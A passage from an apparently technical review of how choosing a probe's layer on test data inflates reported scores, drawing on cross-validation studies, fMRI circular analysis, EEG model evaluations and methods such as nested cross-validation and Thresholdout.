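### Why cross-validating each layer does not remove the bias

Many studies cross-validate the probe at every layer and report the best cross-validated score. That score tends to be too high because the same scores are used to choose the layer, even though no probe is scored on an example it trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, for instance, five probes per layer each train on four-fifths of the data and are scored on the remaining fifth. If the layer is fixed in advance, the average of the five scores is a nearly unbiased estimate, though it tends to be slightly low because each probe trains on less data than the final one will.

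But each layer's cross-validated score still depends on a finite set of examples, so it has sampling error. Picking the largest of 32 such scores favours layers whose errors happen to raise their scores, as before. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first clearly distinguishing the use of cross-validation to choose a model from its use to assess one. Reporting the best layer's score uses the same round of cross-validation for both.

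Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated data. Their concern was gene-expression studies, which, like probing studies, have few examples and thousands of dimensions. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 per class, and 6,000 random features with the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could do better than chance. They tuned each classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, then measured its true error on 20,000 new samples. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for a nearest-centroid classifier with one tuned setting and 41.7% for a support vector machine with two, while the true error was 50.0% for both.

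A single study can be much further off than the average. The nearest-centroid classifier seemed to have an error below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets, even though all the datasets were pure noise.

Varma and Simon also argue that the bias is general. Suppose $K$ settings have the same true error and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. The chance that the lowest estimate falls below the true error is then $1-(1/2)^K$, or 97% for five settings. This formula assumes independent estimates, so the probability is lower for the correlated layers of one network.

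When Varma and Simon repeated the whole tuning process inside an outer round of cross-validation, the optimism disappeared. On random data, the nearest-centroid classifier's estimated error averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. Leaving out one sample leaves its class outnumbered 20 to 19, which pushes the prediction towards the wrong class. This is a more likely cause of the excess than the one they give, training on 39 samples instead of 40, because a smaller training set cannot raise the true error above 50% on random data.

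### Overfitting the selection criterion

Even when each option's score is unbiased, the best score can be biased. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show this with a classifier that has two hyperparameters. They kept its 256 training points fixed and drew 100 validation sets of 64 points each. At any setting, the validation error averaged over the 100 sets was close to the true error. Picking the setting with the lowest error on a single set normally worked well, though some sets led to a poor choice. But that lowest error was strongly biased downwards. With validation sets of 256 points, the chosen settings were much closer to the best one.

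They call this over-fitting in model selection, because the search fits the peculiarities of the validation set much as training fits those of the training set. It can make the classifier itself worse. In another experiment, they compared a classifier with one width parameter for all its inputs to a version with a separate width for each. The second version included the first as a special case, so with ideal tuning it could never do worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs, the extra parameters improved the selection criterion but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. The second version was significantly better on only one of 13 datasets.

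One of the evaluation procedures they criticise closely resembles common practice in probing. The researcher tunes the hyperparameters once on the full dataset, fixes them, and then runs cross-validation on the same data. In a probing study, this would mean sweeping all the layers on the whole dataset, choosing layer 17, and reporting its five-fold accuracy. On all 13 datasets, this procedure gave a lower error than tuning afresh inside every training fold, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. These differences are modest, but only two hyperparameters were tuned, and some of the differences were as large as those typically found between competing methods.

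Cawley and Talbot found that comparisons can be unfair even when every method gets the same biased treatment. They examined a widely used procedure that tunes each method on the first five of many train-test splits and applies the median settings to all of them. On 5 of the 13 datasets, it helped one classifier significantly more than another. The bias was largest for the methods with the noisiest selection criteria. Part of this advantage came from taking the median rather than from reusing test data, but the problem carries over to probes. Reporting a logistic-regression probe's best score across 32 layers and four penalty strengths gives it 128 chances to score well by luck, compared with one for a baseline that sees only the prompt's length and gets a single attempt.

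### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain imaging. In functional MRI, researchers measure activity in many thousands of small volumes called voxels, and often train a linear classifier on these measurements to predict what a person is seeing or doing. This is similar to probing, with voxels in place of the numbers in an activation.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) analysed recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. They used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier was more than 90% accurate at identifying both the category of the object and the judgement the person had been asked to make about it.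 It was equally accurate when they replaced the recordings with random numbers.

They then selected the voxels without the test data. Accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the type of judgement in the real recordings. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but stayed significant. The judgement result was therefore spurious and the category result was real but exaggerated, a difference the original scores did not show.

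Voxel selection involves far more possible choices than picking one of 32 layers, so a layer sweep should rarely produce distortions this large. Selecting individual neurons or sparse features on the whole dataset is more like voxel selection. In both cases, splitting the data into training and test sets after the selection does not remove the bias.

Circular selection can also make two conditions appear to differ when they do not. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by searching for voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B on the same data. The comparison found a significantly stronger response to A in 20 of 100 runs at the 5% level, when a valid test would find one in about 5.

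Kriegeskorte and colleagues also surveyed the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 contained an analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions might be small and some claims might not depend on the affected analysis. Similarly, when researchers choose a probe's best layer on test data, the score is suspect, but whether this matters depends on how much the score is inflated and on what the paper claims.

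### A wrong claim about which layer is best

A reported score can be nearly right even when the claim about which layer is best is wrong. Suppose one of 32 layers has a true AUROC of 0.81 and the other 31 have 0.80, with errors correlated at 0.9 across layers. On 100 test examples, the top score is too high by about 0.03, but the truly best layer scores highest only about 11% of the time, so a claim that the property is most readable at the top-scoring layer is usually wrong. With 1,000 independent examples, the truly best layer scores highest about 58% of the time.

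Choosing the layer on separate data corrects the score, but the chosen layer may still be no better than others. Di Cicco chose the layer by cross-validation within the training data and repeated the process over 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and each of the other five layers in at least two. The average test AUROC of 0.881 is a fair estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. It does not show that layer 30 is special, and Di Cicco describes the neighbouring layers as statistically indistinguishable.

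A plateau of equally good layers affects the two errors differently. Picking the wrong layer there does not reduce real performance, so the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know where the network computes a property, but not to someone who only wants a working detector.

### A false trend with model size

Larger models usually have more layers, so there are more chances for one of their layers to score high by chance. Suppose a researcher compares the best layer of a 12-layer model with the best layer of an 80-layer model on 100 test examples, and every layer of both models has a true AUROC of 0.80. If the errors in the layers' measured scores are independent, the best score averages 0.87 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger one, which therefore appears to represent the property better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the averages are 0.823 and 0.834. With 1,000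 examples and the same correlation, the false difference is less than 0.004.

The confound is therefore unlikely to explain a large trend, but it could produce a small, steady one across a family of models tested on few examples. The effect may be smaller in practice than in these figures. If each layer of a deep network changes the activations less than each layer of a shallow one, the extra layers' errors will be more correlated, so those layers will add few independent chances to score well by luck.

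Acharya and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of spelling. One of their main findings was that some information about a word's letters becomes easier to read in larger models. In early runs, they probed every fourth layer and used the best one, which gave deeper models more candidate layers. In the final analysis, they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of their 16 models and chose the layer for each test fold using the other folds. They had decided in advance to restate their early results if the best-layer score exceeded the held-out score by more than 0.03 on average and the excess correlated with depth at more than 0.5.

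The excess ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks, and its correlation with depth was negative for most of them. Its size is about what the formula predicts, since 12 equally good layers with 800 examples, a true accuracy of 0.8 and errors correlated at 0.9 would give 0.007. But every model had 12 layers to choose from in this comparison, so it could not show how much the deeper models had gained by chance from extra layers. Comparison with the early runs gives more direct evidence. Accuracy per task changed by between −0.021 and +0.004 from the early runs to the final analysis, although the final analysis also changed how the probes were fitted. The gains with model size remained when every model had the same number of layers to choose from, so unequal numbers of layers did not create them.

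## How large the inflation has been when measured

To measure how much choosing the layer on test data inflates a score, a study must compare two scores from the same test set, the best score of any layer and the score of the layer that did best on separate selection data. Where researchers have made this comparison, or a similar one, the difference has ranged from zero to 0.19.

### Six EEG models

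The fullest measurement comes from outside language models. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They tested five published models and one of their own. At each internal stage of a network, they averaged the activations over tokens and fitted a logistic-regression probe. They then found the stage $\hat s$ with the best validation score and computed the selection penalty,

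$$\pi=\max_s M_s^{\text{test}}-M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}},$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the probe's test score at stage $s$. The penalty cannot be negative, and it is zero when the validation and test sets favour the same stage.

The penalty averaged 0.034 across 36 combinations of six models, three benchmarks and two versions of each model, one pretrained and one with random weights. The largest penalty was 0.191, for a model called EEGPT. A few large values raised the average, and the median was about 0.017. Ten penalties were zero, and all six above 0.05 came from the smallest benchmark, APAVA.

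| Benchmark | What the probe predicts | Test data | Mean penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or not (AUROC) | 159 five-second windows, 4 people | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | which of four movements a person is imagining (accuracy) | 1,152 windows, 2 people | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | which of two movements a person is imagining (AUROC) | 2,600 windows | 0.011 | 0.041 |

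On the two larger benchmarks, the measured average excess falls within the range predicted by the formula for the expected maximum. For twelve equally good stages (the number in the team's own model) with scores typical of these benchmarks, the formula gives an average excess of 0.007 to 0.023 on BCI IV 2a and 0.006 to 0.018 on Lee2019. The lower figures assume that the stages' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the higher ones assume that the errors are independent.

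On APAVA, the formula gives at most 0.058 for a true AUROC of 0.80, less than the measured 0.075. The formula treats the 159 windows as independent, but they come from four people. All of one person's windows share a label, because the label is whether that person has Alzheimer's disease. The effective sample is therefore closer to four than to 159. BCI IV 2a has only two test people, but each imagines all four movements, so a person's peculiarities are not tied to one label.

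### What the penalty includes

The selection penalty isn't a pure measure of inflation. Write $\theta_s$ for the true score of stage $s$ and $\theta_{\text{best}}$ for the highest of them. If the validation and test sets are independent samples from the same source, the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\max_s M_s^{\text{test}}]-\theta_{\text{best}}\bigr)+\bigl(\theta_{\text{best}}-\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\hat s}]\bigr).$$

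The gap between the test-selected and validation-selected scores has two parts. The first is the amount by which the test-selected score overstates the best stage's performance. The second is the performance lost because selection on a finite validation set sometimes yields a worse stage. A small validation set increases this loss even if the test-selected score is accurate.

On APAVA, the public model LuMamba scored 0.145 lower when the stage to probe was chosen on validation data rather than on the test set. Most of this penalty came from a poor choice on 157 validation windows, as the chosen stage scored 0.139 below the output stage. Deciding in advance to probe the output stage would have lost only 0.006 compared with the test-selected score. Another model, LUNA, beat its random-weight version on APAVA by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because nearly tied validation scores led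 to different stages being chosen.

The average of 0.034 is therefore best read as the gap between two ways of reporting a probe, and a rough upper estimate of how much the test-selected score overstates the best stage's performance.

### Middle layers that seemed better than the output

Researchers often probe every layer to find out whether a middle layer holds more information than the output. Choosing the best layer by its test score biases this comparison against the output. The output is one of the candidates, so the best score can never be lower than the output's.

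In 9 of the 36 combinations, a middle stage seemed better than the output when Jeon and colleagues chose it on the test set, but scored more than 0.01 below the output when they chose it on validation. They conclude that the apparent advantage in these cases was an artefact. In four of the nine, the test-selected advantage was small, at under 0.01. The two largest advantages were 0.105 and 0.068, both on APAVA, and a reader could easily have mistaken either for a finding about the model.

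A middle stage still had a real advantage in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, on Lee2019 in the team's own model, where a probe on an early stage scored 0.709 and a probe on the output scored 0.507, barely above chance. Jeon and colleagues had noticed this drop while developing the model, which led them to do the wider evaluation.

### The untrained twins

A gap between layers that holds up on new data may still have nothing to do with what the model learned. Jeon and colleagues test for this with untrained "twins", which have the same architecture but random weights. In their own model, the twin's gap on Lee2019 was almost as large as the trained model's (0.183 against 0.202), so the gap came from the architecture. Five of the 11 gaps that held up on new data were in untrained twins.

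The untrained twins were also compared with the pretrained models on overall scores for four further sets of tasks, with the stage chosen on validation data. The twin matched or beat the pretrained version for three of six models on sleep staging, three of six on emotion recognition, two of five on imagined movement and one of six on detecting a brain response to a stimulus. A probe on the signal's power in five frequency bands, computed without any network, beat every model on emotion recognition and imagined movement.

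Reporting test-selected scores would have overstated the average benefit of pretraining by about 0.026. The penalties average 0.047 for the pretrained versions and 0.021 for the untrained ones, and the pretrained average is higher on all three benchmarks. The difference is uncertain because each untrained version is a single random draw. Two draws of the same untrained version differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most.

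Jeon and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They had evaluated versions of their own model on Lee2019 while building it, and they did not adopt the rule of choosing on validation data until they had seen their first results. This has little effect on the penalties, because anyone with the stage-by-stage scores can recompute them.

### Studies that found little

Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller excess in their spelling study, from 0.001 to 0.019. Each of these figures is an average over 16 models, so the comparable EEG figure is the average of 0.034, not the maximum of 0.191. The spelling figures may also be slightly too low, because they chose the layer for each test fold using scores from probes trained partly on that fold, as they acknowledge.

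Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide less direct evidence. They asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best for steering a model towards it. For each of three language models, they fixed one layer in advance, at about 44% of the model's depth. To check this choice, they probed ten depths, picking the best of six directions at each depth on one held-out split and scoring it on a second. For truthfulness and sentiment, the layer fixed in advance came within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer in every model.

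Sadeghi and Becker used the first split to choose the direction, not the layer, so this was not a test of layer selection. Even so, reporting the best layer on the second split instead of the one they had fixed would have raised their scores by at most 0.006.

The comparison in Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, is weaker than it looks. They probed 11 language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, after compressing the activations to a few dimensions chosen for their relation to the label. As a check on selection bias, they ran nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chose among ten numbers of dimensions and an outer loop scored the choice on questions that the inner loop had not used. They compared this with ordinary cross-validation on two models:

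| Model | Ordinary | Nested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.910 | 0.905 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.761 | 0.788 | −0.026 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that selection did not inflate their results. But the ordinary arm was fixed at eight dimensions for both models, whereas a test of selection bias would have used the best-scoring setting. The best-scoring setting cannot do worse on average than a fixed one on the same data, so a negative difference suggests that the two arms differed in more than selection. Eight was probably a poor choice for GPT-2-Large, whose AUROC in a separate sweep was 0.791 with three dimensions and 0.741 with eight.

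It is also unclear whether the check covered the choice of layer. The main text describes the inner loop as choosing both layer and dimension, but the appendix that gives the procedure lists only dimensions. The headline AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 come from each model's best layer, and these two differences are little evidence of how much choosing that layer raised them.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared validation and test scores at the same layer. His probes predicted how badly a language model would do on each token, and he scored them by a rank correlation that controls for the model's confidence and the size of its activations. He swept the layers once, shortlisted the best few, chose one of them using validation data, and scored it on a test split.

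Across 12 models, validation and test scores differed by 4.3% on average, but this figure counts rises and falls alike, so it isn't an estimate of inflation. The largest difference was a fall from 0.275 to 0.236, or 14.1%. Carmichael attributes this fall to noise, since the test score averaged three random seeds and the validation score seven. Nine of the 12 models scored lower on the test split, as expected from selection bias, but slightly harder test text would have had the same effect.

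### Why the results differ

The number of options explains very little of the disagreement. Sadeghi and Becker compared ten layers, Acharya and colleagues twelve, and the EEG team's own model had twelve stages. Going from ten options to twelve raises the expected maximum by only 6%.

The amount of independent test data explains much more. The large penalties on APAVA come from four people's recordings. The spelling study had 800 examples per task, and at an accuracy of 0.80, even independent errors would produce an excess of only 0.023. Sadeghi and Becker's second split had about 1,470 answers for truthfulness and 500 reviews for sentiment, and their AUROCs were mostly above 0.95, where sampling error is smaller. The truthfulness answers came in groups of about seven per question, which reduced the effective sample size, but it was still far larger than on APAVA.

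When layers score about the same, chance has more influence on which one is picked, but picking the wrong one lowers the score less. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of Sadeghi and Becker's models, the scores for truthfulness at four successive depths were 0.961, 0.966, 0.965 and 0.961, so a noisy choice among them would lower the score by at most about 0.005. In Carmichael's models, the top three layers differed by less than 0.015. Scores varied much more across layers for some EEG models on APAVA, where choosing LuMamba's layer on validation data lowered its score by 0.145.

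Correlation between layers is harder to assess, because estimating it requires the probe's score on every example at every layer, which Sadeghi and Becker did not store for truthfulness and sentiment. The EEG penalties allow a rough guess. If all the stages were equally good, the average penalties on BCI IV 2a and Lee2019 would imply correlations of about 0.5 and 0.65. The true values are probably higher, since part of each penalty comes from choosing on validation data. Stages of an EEG network may still be less alike than neighbouring layers of a language model, which would increase the inflation, because they include signal filters and convolutions as well as transformer layers.

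### Heavily reused test sets in machine learning

Other areas of machine learning have reused test data for longer, and the results have mostly been reassuring. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet images for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on new images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If the gains had come from years of reuse, they should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

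*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle bases the final ranking on separate data that is used only once. The study compared the public and final scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

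Reusing a test set may inflate scores more in probing studies than in image classification, mainly because probing test sets are much smaller. ImageNet's standard evaluation set has 50,000 images. Suppose a researcher picks the best of 1,000 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent errors. On 50,000 images, the winning score is too high by about 0.6 percentage points. On 100 prompts, the best score from only 32 such classifiers is too high by about 9 points. Correlated errors shrink both figures, but the probes' errors would have to be far more correlated than the image classifiers' to make the figures equal. If the prompts also come from a few templates, the effective sample is even smaller.

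The reassuring ImageNet result was also about rankings, which can stay correct even when every score is too high. A probing study usually relies on the score itself, for instance to argue that a property is readable at all or that a detector is good enough to use. Kaggle avoids inflated scores by keeping data that contestants cannot use to choose their submissions. A study that uses test scores to choose its best layer, then reports that layer's score, has no such data left.

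## How to choose a layer without using the test set

To report a fair score, a researcher has to choose the layer on data that isn't used to compute that score, or avoid choosing a layer. There are several ways to do this, which differ in how much data they need and what the final score describes, but all of them need grouped splits.

### A three-way split

1. Assign whole groups, such as templates, to a training set, a selection set and a test set.
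2. Fit a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Score every probe on the selection set and choose a layer by a rule written down beforehand.
4. If more training data would help, refit the probe at that layer on the training and selection sets together.
5. Score this one probe on the test set, once.

The result estimates how well this particular probe would do on new examples from the same source, which anyone planning to use the probe needs to know. However, the selection and test sets leave less data for training.

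Every choice has to be made on the selection set, not just the choice of layer. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, used one validation set to choose the layer, the type of probe and its regularisation. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict the kind of event that would come next in a story or several events later. They split each model's 500 stories into 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They chose one layer per model by its validation score, averaged over every number of events ahead, and used that layer in every comparison with other predictors. An average of several scores is usually less noisy than any one of them, and choosing one layer is less affected by luck than choosing a separate layer for each distance.

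The selection set can often be smaller than the test set. Suppose the true AUROCs of 32 layers have a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9. A layer chosen on 100 examples is on average about 0.008 worse than the best one. Choosing on 400 examples reduces this gap to about 0.002. The test score on 100 examples has a standard error of 0.045, so extra examples are usually more useful in the test set.

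It helps to calculate how precise the test set's estimates will be before running anything. Ravulapalli and colleagues were mainly interested in trials that the model got wrong, so they required the test set to contain at least 30 such trials in expectation. Even with 30 trials, an accuracy of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.091.

### Nested cross-validation

With only a few hundred examples, a single small test set gives a very noisy score. Nested cross-validation lets many different examples serve as test data in turn:

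1. Split the groups into outer folds, and set one fold aside as the test fold.
2. Run an inner round of cross-validation on the remaining data for every layer and setting, and choose the best combination.
3. Refit the probe with that combination on all the data outside the test fold.
4. Score it on the test fold.
5. Repeat with each outer fold as the test fold, and average the scores.

The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe works on a dataset of this size, rather than how well any one probe works. To get a probe to use, the researcher repeats the inner selection on all the data and fits a probe to the chosen layer. The nested score is a reasonable estimate of that probe's performance, though usually slightly low because the final probe has more training data.

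Di Cicco's study of code correctness is a good example. The model solved 178 of the 444 programming tasks at its first attempt. Di Cicco used 50 random outer splits instead of fixed folds, each with about 355 tasks for training and 89 for testing. Within each training set, five-fold cross-validation compared all 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalty strengths. This takes 50 × 5 × 40 = 10,000 fits, which is manageable for logistic regression.

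The outer AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 splits, with a 95% interval of ±0.008. That interval is too narrow for a claim about new tasks, because every split reuses the same 444 tasks. More splits would narrow it further without adding information about other tasks. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a wider interval of about ±0.035, based on 178 positives and 266 negatives.

Di Cicco evaluated the baseline, a classifier given only the prompt's length, by the same procedure, including the choice of penalty strength. It scored 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.842.

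#### What 16 wins out of 50 means

Layer 30 was chosen in only 16 of the 50 splits, so 34 of the scores in the 0.881 average came from probes at other layers.

The 50 splits are not independent, because any two outer training sets share about 80% of their tasks. A chance feature of the 444 tasks that favours one layer will therefore favour it in many splits, so even a layer chosen in all 50 might not be the best on new tasks. Frequent changes in the chosen layer are more informative, because they show that swapping a fifth of the tasks can change the choice.

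The instability is harmless here because the eight layers score almost the same. If their scores differed more, an unstable selection procedure would sometimes choose a poor layer and lower the outer score. A study should therefore report how often each layer was chosen, along with every layer's score.

All 16 times that layer 30 scored best, it did so with the strongest penalty tried, so testing even stronger penalties might improve the probe. The score of 0.881 is still fair for the range that Di Cicco searched.

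### Repeated half-splits

Sometimes a researcher has already fitted a probe at every layer and scored them all on a single evaluation set. Splitting that set in half many times gives a fairer score without refitting any probes:

1. Store every layer's output for every evaluation example.
2. Divide the groups in the evaluation set at random into halves A and B.
3. Choose the best layer on A and record its score on B, then choose on B and record the score on A.
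4. Repeat with a few hundred random divisions and average the recorded scores.

The average estimates how well a layer does when chosen on half of the evaluation set. It tends to be slightly low because having half the data makes the choice noisier. In the earlier example with 32 layers, choosing on 50 examples instead of 100 raises the average loss from 0.008 to 0.012. As with Di Cicco's splits, repeating the division does not add data.

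Half-splits also show whether layers' scores rise and fall together. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) divided 8,400 test items from a machine-learning competition in half 20 times. The 50 leading entries tended to do better on the same half, probably because related classifiers failed on the same items. Probes at neighbouring layers are likely to show the same pattern.

This method corrects only for choices that the researcher repeats inside each half. If the researcher dropped a difficult template after seeing its results, splitting the remaining examples cannot correct for that choice.

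### A layer fixed in advance

1. Before scoring any probe on the test set, write down the layer and the reason for it.
2. Fit a probe at that layer on the training data.
3. Score it on the test set.
4. If the other layers' scores are of interest, report them separately as a description.

Fixing the layer in advance requires no data for selection, and the score describes one probe at one layer. However, the chosen layer may be a poor one. Sadeghi and Becker's fixed layer did almost as well as the best one, but no single depth works well in every case. The layers that Ravulapalli and colleagues chose on validation data ranged from 49% to 92% of the way through the network across their 16 models.

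A layer chosen in an earlier study may not suit a new model. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 20 of 32 for probing high-stakes conversations, or 62.5% of the model's depth. An earlier study had used the same training data with a 70-billion-parameter model and chosen layer 31 of 80, or 39%. At that relative depth, Bajwa and Poesio would have used layer 12. The two studies also used different probes and different criteria for choosing the layer, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

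If an earlier study picked the layer with the best score on a public test set, a later study that uses both that layer and that test set inherits the selection bias.

### An average over a band of layers

1. Name the band in advance, for example the middle third of the network.
2. Fit a probe at each layer in the band on the training data.
3. Put the probes' outputs on a common scale, using the training data, and average them for each example.
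4. Score the averaged output on the test set.

The score describes a detector that averages the outputs of probes from a band of layers. Averaging can cancel some of the probes' separate errors, and it reduces the effect of one badly chosen layer. However, a wide band may include layers that carry little information, and the method cannot support a claim about any one layer. Averaging the layers' AUROCs instead would describe a typical layer in the band, but there might be no detector with that score.

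Choosing a band of neighbouring layers by its score is still selection. Bajwa and Poesio steered their model at five such layers because the effect was spread across them. They picked the five with the largest combined effect, measured on training data, so the choice did not use their test sets.

### Ties and flat profiles

When many layers score almost the same on the selection set, the top score is a poor reason to prefer one of them, and a tie rule makes the choice predictable. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. They chose each probe's layer using a held-out 20% of its training data, where most layers scored close to 1.0. Among the layers within 0.005 of the best score, they chose the one nearest the middle of the model.

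Suppose layers 9, 15 and 23 of a 32-layer model score 0.995, 0.996 and 0.998, and all the others score below 0.993. Choosing the top score gives layer 23, while a rule that breaks near-ties in favor of the middle gives layer 15. The selection set can't show which layer is better, so the preference for the middle has to be justified by other evidence, such as earlier results with similar probes.

In *PRISM*, a study of steering models that call software tools, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) break exact ties in score by choosing the earliest layer, as Bajwa and Poesio do. Exact ties are rare in large selection sets, so tiny differences in score often still decide the layer. Bonás and colleagues used a more tolerant rule for steering strength, choosing the weakest setting within one standard error of the best.

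The same idea works for layers if the tolerance is the standard error of the difference between two layers' scores. For an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 examples, with errors correlated at 0.9 between the layers, this is about $0.045\times\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}=0.02$. A fixed tolerance of 0.005 would be too strict in this case, though it may suit scores near 1.0, where sampling error is smaller.

The researcher has to choose the rule for breaking ties between layers before seeing any test scores. Trying several rules and keeping the one with the best test score would be another way of using the test set to choose the layer.

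### When the selection set leads to a bad layer

Choosing a layer on separate data keeps the test score fair, but it does not guarantee a good layer. Bonás and colleagues used 35 scenarios to fit probes and steering directions, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the steering strength and 40 for the final test, and they kept related requests in the same split. To choose the layer, they had each model answer each of the 16 scenarios 32 times in each of five languages, for a total of 2,560 responses per model. They then picked the layer whose probe best predicted, before the model answered, whether it would make a harmful tool call.

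One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, made a harmful call in only two of its 2,560 responses, and both came from the same family of related requests. The chosen layer's balanced accuracy of 96.9% is the average of 100% on those two responses and about 94% on the safe ones. Almost any layer that classified the two harmful responses correctly would have scored well.

The 16 scenarios belonged to 11 families, and only one family had any harmful responses from this model. A bootstrap resample of 11 families leaves out any given one with probability $(10/11)^{11}=0.35$. The family with harmful responses was missing from 3,491 of 10,000 resamples, so balanced accuracy was undefined in those. Bonás and colleagues warn that the layer chosen for this model is less reliable for this reason. Two other models gave 318 and 1,715 harmful responses on the same scenarios.

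Before comparing layers, researchers should count the positive examples in the selection set and the groups they come from. If there are too few of either, researchers can collect more or choose the layer in advance.

Even a large selection set can lead to a poor choice of layer if it differs too much from the intended use. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), two probes used layers 4 and 5, chosen by validation, and scored weakly or near chance on most of the evaluations. It is best to choose the layer using examples that resemble the intended use and share no groups with the test set.

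The criterion used to choose a layer may not suit the study's purpose. Bajwa and Poesio used a difference-of-means probe to choose one layer for all five of their probes, and acknowledge that this slightly favours the difference-of-means probes. Bonás and colleagues note that the layer where a probe best predicts harmful calls may not be the layer where steering works best.

### When researchers use a test set more than once

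All these procedures assume that the test score does not influence later choices. If a researcher sees a poor test score, rewrites the training pairs and tests again, the test set has become a selection set. The same can happen across papers when each group builds on whatever scored best on a shared benchmark. Bonás and colleagues say their evaluation is not an independent replication because they had already seen earlier results on their final scenarios.

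Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have fixed this.

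The simplest solution is to evaluate the final version of the probe on a fresh test set. With synthetic pairs, this means writing new templates and topics after making every choice about the probe.

If researchers cannot get a fresh test set, they can limit how often they consult the old one and how much each answer reveals. With 1,000 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the measured accuracy of a probe fixed in advance is within 0.043 of its true accuracy with at least 95% confidence. If the researchers first use the test set to answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a probe's accuracy exceeds 0.8, the answers can lead to at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different final probes. A margin of 0.073 covers all of them at the same confidence level, which is still usable. Exact scores would allow far more outcomes and so need a wider margin.

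#### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to let an analyst consult a held-out set many times. A program keeps the held-out set hidden and answers queries about it. In probing, a query would be a probe's average accuracy. The program starts with a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and adds random noise to $T$. For each query, it does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
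2. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

With Thresholdout, the analyst learns very little about the held-out set while the training score is accurate. When the training score is inaccurate, the noise added to the answer limits how much it depends on any one held-out example. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the simulation with random labels.

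The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that each query is an average of per-example values between 0 and 1. Accuracy is such an average, but AUROC is not, because it compares pairs of examples. The approach does, however, extend to other statistics that a single example can barely change.

Small probing datasets have far fewer examples than the guarantee requires. For 32 queries, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's theorem requires about 4.8 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. The theorem is very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation, but they still had 10,000 held-out examples, with a threshold of 0.04. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is also 0.04, so chance alone would often use up the budget.

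Linear probes often fit their training data perfectly, so the training score of 1.0 would differ from the held-out score on nearly every query. The theorem allows other estimates in place of the training average, and a cross-validated score from the training data would be a better choice.

#### The Ladder

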